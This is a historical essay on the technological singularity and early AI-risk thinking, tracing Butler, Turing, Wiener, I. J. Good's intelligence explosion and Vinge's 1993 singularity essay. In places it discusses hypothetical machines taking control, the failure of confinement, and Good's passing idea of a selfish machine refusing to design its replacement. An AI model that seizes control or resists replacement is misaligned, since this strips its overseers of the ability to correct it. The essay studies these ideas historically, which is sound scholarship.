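# The technological singularity and converging technologies in the early history of AI risk

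## What did "singularity" and "converging technologies" mean, and who worried first?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by greater-than-human intelligence, moves beyond what humans can predict or control. Most writers mean an artificial mind, though some include human minds improved by computers or biology. "Converging technologies" is a newer term from science policy. Technologies converge when advances in one field become working tools in another, so that nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and the study of the mind begin to develop as a single enterprise. Enthusiasts hoped the combined fields would produce cures and abilities that none could produce alone. Critics feared that a hazard from one field could pass into another, for example if machines gained the ability of living things to copy themselves.

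People first worried about machines. In 1863 a New Zealand newspaper printed a letter urging readers to destroy every machine, and in 1921 the Czech playwright Karel Čapek staged a robot revolt. Several mathematicians wrote about the danger between 1948 and 1960. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. Most later discussion starts from *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay by the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993). Worry about merging technologies came much later. The engineer Eric Drexler warned in 1986 of molecular machines that copy themselves, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy treated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as one danger. From 2001 US officials promoted the merging of four fields under the label NBIC. The philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped such dangers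 as existential risks in 2002 and published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks toward 0, and it has no value at 0. The absolute value of x is finite everywhere but also has a singularity at 0, where its graph has a corner and the slope jumps from −1 to +1. In physics, the best-known singularity is the center of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity yield infinite curvature and stop giving usable answers.

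Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, drew on both mathematics and physics for the word "singularity". From mathematics he took the loss of some regular property, and noted that a singularity need not involve infinity. From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change and where observers can know less about what lies beyond. Exponential growth has no mathematical singularity. A quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date. People who base a singularity on such growth are therefore using the word in the looser sense of a limit on what people can foresee. Vinge used it in this sense when he first used the word in print, in a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. In the passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints in its entry *Singularity*, he wrote that human history would reach a turning point that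 people could no more see past than they can see into the "knotted space-time" of a black hole.

The word had been applied to technological progress a generation earlier. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and the theory of computing machines, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), also a mathematician, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

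That one sentence is the whole record. Ulam gave no date and did not make clear which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function can behave in almost any way, depending on the direction of approach. For example, e^(1/z) grows toward infinity as z approaches 0 from the positive side and shrinks toward 0 as z approaches from the negative side. Both men were mathematicians and would have known this, but Ulam did not indicate that either meant the term in this sense. The passage does not mention intelligent machines.

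Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. Without such minds, he wrote, people would merely get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. In a 2001 interview, which the entry *Singularity* also quotes, he acknowledged that he and von Neumann agreed on the outcome, a future that nobody can know in advance, though they differed over its cause.

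### Three claims under one word

Such disagreements multiplied as the word spread. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he had co-founded, the American writer on AI risk Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a moderate claim and a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is the view that technological progress speeds up because new technology helps create more technology, so people who expect the next few decades to resemble the last few will underestimate the change. The strong version holds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as its leading advocate.

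Vinge's own view concerns unpredictability. Yudkowsky called it the "event horizon", after the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light escapes. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once something smarter takes over the work, the results will differ in kind from anything in the past. In the strong version, only a mind at least as intelligent as a superhuman one could foresee what it would do, so the future beyond that point is completely unpredictable to us. Yudkowsky illustrated this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue: anyone who could predict its moves could play chess at its level. But the example also shows that the strong version goes too far, because a weak player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict with great confidence that it will win.

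The remaining claim is *self-improvement*, or the intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky credited to Good and to himself. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can in turn raise intelligence, each gain makes the next one easier to find. In the strong version, the process behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. If every improvement leads, on average, to r further improvements of about the same size, then with r at 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, counting itself, before the process dies out. With r even slightly above 1, the expected total keeps growing until the machines reach physical limits. Yudkowsky's strong claim was that r does exceed 1, but he offered no estimate of it in the post, so the analogy describes a possibility without giving a reason to expect it.

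The moderate claims are broadly compatible, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post acknowledged, but the strong ones contradict each other. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. That forecast assumes that people can see beyond the event horizon, and that progress will keep its old pace after machines much faster than human neurons have taken over the research. So evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others. A long record of cheaper computing is relevant to acceleration, but it does not establish that a machine could redesign itself. The conversation that Ulam reported covered acceleration and unpredictability but not self-improvement.

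### From Butler to Wiener

Samuel Butler, an Englishman who later became a well-known novelist, wrote the New Zealand letter of 1863. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanization and evolution in the nineteenth century, he obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after reaching the colony and published a dialogue about it in the *Press* of Christchurch before the letter appeared there. The letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, was published in June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius and applied Darwin's theory to machinery. Butler wrote that machines had advanced from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* faster than any animal lineage could evolve. He argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. Engineers kept adding self-regulating devices, which he predicted would one day serve machines as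 intellect has served humans.

Butler expected humans to lose their supremacy gradually rather than in a revolt, as more of them spent their lives tending machines. The machines would depend on people for feeding, repair and reproduction, and would treat them about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs. He called for "war to the death" against machines, with none spared. He took the objection that society could not manage without machines as proof that human servitude had begun.

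The blogger lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, put Butler's 1863 letter at the start of a timeline of ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, and counted it as a call for relinquishment, which means deliberately abandoning a technology because it is too dangerous. Butler later reworked the idea as a chapter of his satirical novel *Erewhon*. Soon after the novel was published, he wrote to Darwin that the theory was "obviously absurd" and that he had first developed it "for mere fun" (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project). He had a reason to play it down, since some critics thought he had been laughing at Darwin. Still, the 1863 letter includes a passage on the courtship and marriage of steam engines, and as a whole it is hard to read as an earnest proposal. Butler made the argument early, but he was probably not worried by it.

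In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", gradual dependence gives way to slaughter. As lukeprog summarizes the plot, the robots grow in power and intelligence and kill every human but one. The play depicted the danger more than it explained how it could arise. Von Neumann was the first to work out in detail how a machine might build another as complex as itself.

In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann explained how a machine could reproduce itself. A machine that builds another machine must apparently contain a full description of its product, plus the apparatus to carry out the description, so it ought to be more complicated than anything it makes. Yet animals reproduce without getting simpler, and over long stretches of evolution they have become more complex. Von Neumann resolved this conflict by imagining a machine floating in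 a reservoir of spare parts. Its component A builds whatever a coded instruction describes, and its component B copies instructions. A controller, C, has A build the machine described by the instruction, has B copy the instruction, then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instruction describes A + B + C, the result is a complete duplicate, instruction included. This process avoids circularity because the machine uses the instruction once as a recipe and once as an object to copy, so the instruction need not contain a description of itself.

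If the instruction also describes an extra device F, the machine builds F along with its own duplicate. A chance change to the part of the instruction describing F passes to the offspring without stopping reproduction, which von Neumann compared to a non-lethal mutation. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on mid-century designs for self-reproducing machines, he wanted machines that could do arbitrary useful tasks as well as reproduce, with the tasks growing more complex as the machines evolved.

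From this von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complication can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can reproduce or even build something higher. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he added that above this critical size the process "can become explosive", with each automaton making others more complex and more capable than itself. lukeprog considers this very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. The ideas are similar, but von Neumann was discussing the logic of construction and reproduction. He admitted that he could not yet define or measure "complication", and he did not present the result as a danger. A machine that copies itself out of loose parts also broadly resembles what people later feared from nanotechnology.

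Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose theory of universal computing machines von Neumann had built on, was more willing to discuss consequences. In a 1951 talk that lukeprog quotes, Turing thought it probable that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they began to think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He was describing improvement through learning and did not suggest that the machines would redesign themselves. He referred his audience to Butler's *Erewhon*. In a BBC broadcast the same year, he said that the danger, if it came at all, would "almost certainly" come within the next thousand years, and that even switching off the power at strategic moments would leave humans feeling greatly humbled. Scholars disagree about how much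 of this was ironic, and Turing proposed no precautions.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), did intend a warning to his fellow scientists when he wrote in the journal *Science*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that reviewed past games and then adjusted the weights it gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such a program could beat the person who had written it, and its designer no longer understood many of the steps by which it reached its moves.

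Two difficulties followed. First, people might eventually understand any machine but do so too late, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. Second, a machine could pursue its programmed goal at the expense of what people wanted. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles, and a machine trained on war games could win on points while losing everything the country cared about. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes to the letter. Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands* had already told such a story, as lukeprog notes. Its machines, ordered to guard people from harm, interfere in every part of life and lobotomize those who resist. If people could not step in once a machine had started, Wiener wrote, they had to make certain beforehand that its built-in goal was the one "which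 we really desire", and not a showy imitation of it.

Wiener's argument does not require a superhuman mind or a runaway process, which makes it more modest than Turing's and harder to dismiss. He thought that the brain would stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time, and his examples were a factory and a board game. But he thought that Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines improved, because their owners wanted them to be both intelligent and obedient, and complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience. His advice was milder than Butler's. He asked scientists to imagine where the full use of their new powers might lead, and to stop assuming that the fastest progress was always the best.

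## What did I. J. Good argue about the ultraintelligent machine?

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a mathematician who spent much of the Second World War breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, where he was the main statistician on a team led by Alan Turing. There the two men discussed intelligent machines and automatic chess players. Good also helped design an improved version of Colossus, an early electronic computer for codebreaking, and according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he produced more than half of the theory for its use. He later wrote hundreds of papers, mostly on probability and statistics. Only a small part of this work is about machines more intelligent than people. His remarks on that subject date from 1959 to 1998, and over that time he came to doubt that people would survive such machines.

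### An explosion in 1959

In December 1958 Good gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM had hired him for a few weeks, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing. Its grid of sensory points fed a layer of artificial neurons through random connections. Rosenblatt hoped that a trainer could teach the machine to tell squares from circles without defining either, by strengthening the neurons that contributed to correct answers. In the published version of the lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) found little evidence for judging the Perceptron, since Rosenblatt had withdrawn his theorems and had not properly reported his experiments. But he approved of the research. He expected an efficient thinking machine to combine a general-purpose computer, for the kinds of thought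 that people had fully analyzed, with partly random networks for the rest.

On the last page, Good argued that once engineers had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. Turing had predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, but he expected them to improve by learning, not by designing better machines. Good expected machines to take over every problem of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He therefore thought the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings", but he did not explain how. Wiener published his warning about carelessly stated goals the following year.

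Good also expected the change to be sudden. He thought that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", a phrase von Neumann had used in 1949 about machines that build machines. If so, people would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore considered it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because that work would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His only suggestion about the pace of progress was to start early, whereas Butler's letter had called for an end to machines.

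Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to build, within a factor of one and a half, or roughly 13 to 30 years. This assumed that people would succeed within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. The main argument against this was the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion. But he expected that within a decade electronic parts would work perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, and he pointed out that engineers can choose among designs intelligently, whereas evolution is blind and wasteful.

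### The lizard and the baby Newton

Good described a route to such a machine in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1962 essay for an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that he edited. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors had human form for only about a million years. Good inferred that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, even though a lizard cannot play checkers. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense. A further small percentage increase in cost would get them "the baby Newton and better". They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

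The last steps look easy because, on the scale of evolution, Newton hardly differs from anyone else. This reasoning treats the time evolution took over each stage as a rough guide to how hard that stage would be for engineers, and Good gave no separate evidence about the difficulty. But it does answer the natural objection that a machine Newton was centuries away because computers could barely do what a small child does. If Good was right, most of the work lay below the level of the child, and progress would seem slow until shortly before it became very fast.

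Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had ever developed. Medicine would advance enormously from one month to the next, and human scientists might have only a minor role. The machines would also need to give political and economic advice, partly to deal with problems they would cause themselves, such as overpopulation if they eliminated disease and unemployment if they designed efficient robots. Some readers might object that a machine could not be "properly motivated" because it felt neither pleasure nor pain. Good replied that a homing missile already behaves as if motivated, and that machines might have feelings after all. Another worry was that a selfish machine would refuse to design its replacement. He thought people could avoid this problem by letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

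Good wanted there to be eventually only one ultraintelligent machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several separate machines might come into conflict. If the first two belonged to the United States and the Soviet Union, he expected them to meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into a single machine, which he called "a possible route to world government". His tone was playful, and he did not explain why machines built by rival governments would merge rather than fight. He had noted only that machines able to act as one would be more economical, and that they could communicate much faster than a human committee.

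Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, 20 years after the IBM lecture, but no such machine appeared. He had allowed for this, writing that people might have to settle for machines that translated languages, retrieved information and composed uninspired music and poetry at great speed. In a note, he considered whether intelligence might have a ceiling because a brain with too many neurons, like a company or country that grows too large, might become impossible to organize. This could explain why people are not more intelligent. But he found other explanations more acceptable, including that a person with a much bigger head would be top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to a machine. He considered it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. If one did, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way to remove it.

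### The 1965 paper

The best-known version of the argument began as two talks, in October 1962 and January 1963. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would soon be far behind.

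Good's argument depends largely on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The first such machine would be the best that human designers had built. By definition it would be a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself. That successor would presumably be a better designer again. An intelligence explosion also depends on how large each improvement would be and how long it would take, which the definition does not settle.

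Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1959 he had wanted people to give the machines an aim, but here he expected the machine to tell people how to control it. They would therefore have to trust its advice before they could check it independently. Later writers often leave out the condition about docility when they quote the passage, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complained in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*.

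Barrat made the same complaint about the paper's first sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good did not say in his opening pages what people needed saving from. He later wrote that such machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with those created by "microbes and men", and that an ultraintelligent machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Barrat cites nuclear weapons, pollution and war as the background, and suggests that a man who had seen computers help to defeat Germany might have looked to them for rescue again. This is plausible, but it is Barrat's reconstruction. Lukeprog quotes a fuller case from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in 1988 that a deadly virus or an asteroid will strike sooner or later, and that a culture must grow quickly in size and competence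 to survive such events. Moravec concluded that it therefore needs intelligent machines, even though they also threaten it.

Good measured the possible value of an ultraintelligent machine in "keynes", a unit based on an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. The machine might be worth a million keynes, or £100,000 trillion, "although the sign is uncertain". The benefit might turn out to be a loss, since the human race might become redundant. He also asked whether such a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle it once it was obsolete. He estimated that simulating every neuron of a brain at ten dollars each might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, about £100 million, and thought that even this sum might be hard to raise before the machine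 existed.

Good's discussion of cost answered B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, who had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a poor investment. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. That made the ultraintelligent machine a more useful comparison than the person Bowden had chosen.

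Good gave no calculation for the doubling, but it fits his 1962 ladder and his remark elsewhere in the paper that most of the struggle would lie in building a machine as intelligent as an ape. He also thought that builders could make up for less ingenuity by spending more money, so that a careless machine with ten trillion components might do as well as a well-designed one with a billion. But he cited an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If they are not, then size is not enough, and doubling the hardware would help only if the design could use it.

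### Subassemblies and artificial neurons

Most of the paper is about how brains recall things and represent meaning, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to imitate a brain. He built on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that keep one another active. In Good's version, an assembly stays active for about half a second. It contains smaller, more tightly connected groups called subassemblies, some of which stay active for about ten seconds longer. Two ideas are associated largely because their assemblies share subassemblies. A person's next thought depends on the senses, the current thought and the subassemblies still active from earlier thoughts. For example, someone reciting the digits of pi cannot tell from a 6 alone which digit follows it. But if traces of 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 are still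 active, each faded to a different degree, the person can recall the next digit, 5, from the combination. On this theory, the meaning of a sentence lies in the subassemblies that it leaves active. Storing meanings also saves space. If people can word each of two propositions in 100 ways, linking every wording of one to every wording of the other takes 10,000 connections, while linking the two meanings takes one.

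Good used the theory to support his bet that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a very large artificial neural network. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, and a computer that worked through long lists of associations would be slow. Human neurons are slow too, so Good reasoned that the brain must search its memory in parallel, with millions of units working at once. A network could also learn what words mean as a child does, through reward and correction, so its designers would not have to solve every problem of meaning first. He imagined artificial neurons connected by tiny radio transmitters, with a large ordinary computer alongside for routine calculation. A robot body might help, since concrete early lessons would be easier for the machine. He admitted that fast and reliable parts might make so much parallelism unnecessary.

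In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), an interview held in December 1993, Good told the statistician David Banks that the Perceptron and Hebb's book had prompted the paper, and that he had thought neural networks "as likely as programming" to lead to an intelligent machine. In the paper itself, he had considered neural networks the more likely route. The leading AI systems of 2026 largely fit his guess. They are large neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware, learn partly by reinforcement and have great facility with language, although they do not follow the subassembly theory. The intelligence explosion does not depend on that theory, or even on neural networks. Good offered both only as guesses about the first ultraintelligent machine, since such machines would design the later ones, and he did not guess on what principles.

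Good replaced his forecast of 1978 with a less precise one, writing that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Until then, he expected people and computers working in very close partnership to do the best intellectual work, and he thought that by about 1980 their successes might attract large grants for further work.

### Safeguards by 1980

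Five years later, Good (1970) gave more attention to the dangers in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. He repeated the suggestion that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within a few decades, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he argued that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the effects would be so enormous, for good or ill, that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980. He also argued that people should attend to the machine's motivation, because they could not count on being able to switch it off.

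Good also asked how bad it would be if machines replaced people altogether. The machines' society might continue in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious, nobody would find it interesting. He valued such a "zombie" world at zero and ranked it above many past human societies, in which a few people lived in luxury and most in misery, because he thought those had negative value. This ranking assumes that suffering can outweigh everything good in a society, and it leaves out what people would lose if a society better than those ended.

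The 1965 paper had some readers. According to lukeprog, the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz repeated its claim about survival in 1974 and added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke used Good's name in *2001: A Space Odyssey* to explain how its computer, HAL 9000, had come to think. The 1970 paper apparently drew some brief attention for what it revealed about Good's secret wartime work. *Intelligence Explosion*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, seems to have been the first article to cite it for its discussion of machine superintelligence, in 2012, 32 years after the date Good had set for settling the safeguards.

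In 1982 Good wrote that after 2,500 years philosophers were nowhere near solving the problems that an ethical machine seemed to raise. He did not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them. This approach adds ethics to the tasks of the docile machine he described in 1965, and it has the same weakness, because until the machine answered, its builders would have to rely on whatever motivation they had already given it.

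### From survival to extinction

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and it might have been lost if his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, had not given Barrat a copy after Good's death. In it, Good quoted the first sentence of his 1965 paper, explained that those were his words during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings," and thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over.

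Barrat, who had counted Good among the optimists, overstates this change by calling it a U-turn. Good's 1959 lecture already gave extermination as one of two outcomes, and in 1965 he did not know whether an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a vast sum or cost one. In 1998 he wrote only that he suspected the worst, in a few sentences of a playful document. He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, but now suspected that the machine he had thought in 1965 could rescue the human race might end it instead.

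He did not explain in detail what had changed. By mentioning the Cold War he may have meant that the danger he once wanted machines to avert had receded, leaving the danger from the machines themselves, but he did not say so in the note. In 1962 he had expected an American and a Soviet machine to join together and perhaps bring about world government, but by 1998 he thought that nobody could stop because nations were competing with each other.

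The steps missing from the note were already in print. In 1966 an author named Cade, whom lukeprog quotes, argued that a nation with a superhuman machine would want to use it for major policy decisions. The machine would give worse advice if the nation withheld information from it, and sharing everything would in effect hand over control. But a country led by such a machine would soon dominate the others, so each government would have to choose between surrendering to its own machine and submitting to another country's.

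## How did Vernor Vinge turn the idea into the Singularity?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematics professor at San Diego State University who, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, retired in 2000 to write fiction full-time. Good had treated the intelligence explosion mainly as a question of how to build the first machine. As a fiction writer, Vinge wanted to describe the world after the explosion and found that he could not.

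### A story nobody could write

The first story Vinge sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about intelligence amplification, as he told an interviewer from *Strange Horizons*. This means raising natural intelligence through computers, networks or biology rather than building a separate artificial mind. The story's hero is a chimpanzee with a computer link to its brain. An obvious sequel would have followed the first human to receive the same treatment, but Vinge never wrote it. When he tried something similar, John Campbell, the editor of *Analog* magazine, turned it down. Campbell's letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to a recollection by Vinge that appears in the online post *Vinge law*.

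An author who calls a character a genius has to come up with the genius's ideas. Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

In 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference, Vinge argued that people could not foresee a world shaped by superhuman minds, just as an author could not write those minds' thoughts. In his January 1983 *Omni* column, excerpted in the dictionary entry *Singularity*, he wrote that this prospect already haunted a number of science fiction writers because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He added that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

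Vinge worked around the problem in his own fiction. In the novella *True Names* (1981), he imagined an artificial mind that thinks very slowly because its hardware is inadequate. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity*, the characters are in suspended animation during the Singularity and emerge after the rest of humanity has vanished. He later wrote stories set in a "Slow Zone" of the galaxy, where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years.

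None of this is evidence that superhuman minds are coming. It is also weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that people could foresee nothing about them. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) gives the example of a dog, which may not understand what a person is doing with a book but still understands a lot about people. Writing a superhuman character's thoughts is harder than predicting some of the effects that character would have. Vinge's critics made a similar distinction in 1998.

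### Four routes to a superhuman mind

In March 1993, Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

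Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly.

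Good had concentrated on the first route. Vinge's list combined computing, biology and the study of the mind, eight years before US officials began to promote merging such fields. His proposals for brain implants, for instance, needed electronics, surgery and a detailed knowledge of how vision works. He mentioned nanotechnology, the other field in the official plan, as a sign of how far technology might go, but not as a separate route.

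Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since people could fail at one and succeed at another. But he acknowledged that the first three relied largely on better computer hardware, and in a later annotated version of the essay he added that the fourth indirectly does too. A long stall in hardware would therefore slow all four.

Vinge argued for a runaway by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried out in living creatures. Humans can try out ideas in their heads, which Vinge estimated lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such mental trials much faster still would bring a similar jump in speed and, as in Good's argument, would design their own successors in even less time. He thought developments people expected in a million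 years, if ever, would probably happen within a century.

The analogy gives a reason to expect faster progress, but no way to calculate how much faster. A mental trial is also only as accurate as the model of the world it relies on. In the 1998 discussion, Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, objected that even very fast thinkers would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it

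Vinge was not satisfied with Good's condition that the machine be docile. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also thought that the singularity would happen if it was possible, even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. Each advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances, like the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, would only ensure that someone else made them first.

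This argument is strong against a ban in one country but less conclusive against an agreement among all the leading countries, because the advantage of cheating depends on how likely the others are to notice. Vinge did not discuss inspection or enforcement. He still held his view in 2008. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, an account of an interview that year, Orban (2024) writes that he and Vinge agreed that misguided attempts to suppress research might drive it to places where people had less control over it.

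Vinge saw that the same competition could be deadly. In his 1998 replies to critics, he imagined two countries with military programs to build a superhuman mind, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently. Each would spy on the other with ever better technology, and in the final hours both would take enormous chances. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event." Replying to Yudkowsky, who had argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable, Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree, but pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies have paired those two claims, whether or not they were true.

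Drexler had also expected superhuman minds and thought them dangerous, but in his 1986 book he hoped people could use them safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge concluded that neither method would work.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could exceed a human one. One, which he called "weak superhumanity," is to think as well as a human but much faster. At a million times human speed, such a mind would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Vinge guessed it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, after tens of thousands of years of its own time.

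"Strong superhumanity" differs from human intelligence in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He evidently thought it wouldn't unless someone also rewired it. He suspected that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak form, and that the strong form was a better guide to the world after the singularity.

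Engineers could produce weak superhumanity just by speeding up a human-level machine, but strong superhumanity would require new ideas about how minds work. In 1998, More accepted the weak form but doubted the strong one. He argued that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not made themselves fundamentally smarter. He thought that millions of fast human-level minds working together would bring impressively rapid improvements, but no sudden break with the past. Vinge's most radical claims therefore depend on strong superhumanity, which Vinge admitted was hard to describe.

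Vinge considered human extinction possible, but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. He pointed to the many ways people treat animals, and argued that a world of superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of about human ability, inside machines or as components of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might seem very human, except for a single-minded devotion to their task that would put a person in a mental hospital today. He thought these minds might be the closest thing to humanity that remained.

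Vinge found hope for better treatment in a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he attributed to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing it in the 1960s but could not find the source. He called the idea wonderful, though he could not easily explain what a powerful mind would gain by following it.

### Was amplifying people any safer?

Vinge thought that even if nobody could prevent the singularity, people might still influence how it began. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where it may not be clear which small push is the right one. This led him to intelligence amplification, which seemed easier than artificial intelligence because the human brain already solves the hardest problems and engineers would not have to understand it fully before adding to it. It was also already happening, often without its developers noticing. He thought a person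 with a PhD and a good computer could probably get a perfect score on any written intelligence test.

Vinge suggested several projects for ordinary computer science departments. Chess tournaments could admit teams of humans and computers, which might encourage research on these partnerships, just as admitting computers had encouraged research on artificial intelligence. Programs that advised people on decisions could also take guidance from them, instead of acting as oracles. Groups could use networks to stay focused on a problem and to separate members' expertise from their egos. He thought the internet was developing fastest of all and might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

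Brain interfaces were more difficult. A link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could communicate only through menus, and because people learn flexibly, it might not have to reach exactly the right neurons. Tapping the optic nerve could provide about a million bits per second, but only if surgeons understood the fine structure of vision and placed a huge number of electrodes precisely. Adding a fast connection without giving up an existing one would be harder still. Vinge therefore suggested installing the connections while a brain was still forming, starting with animal embryos.

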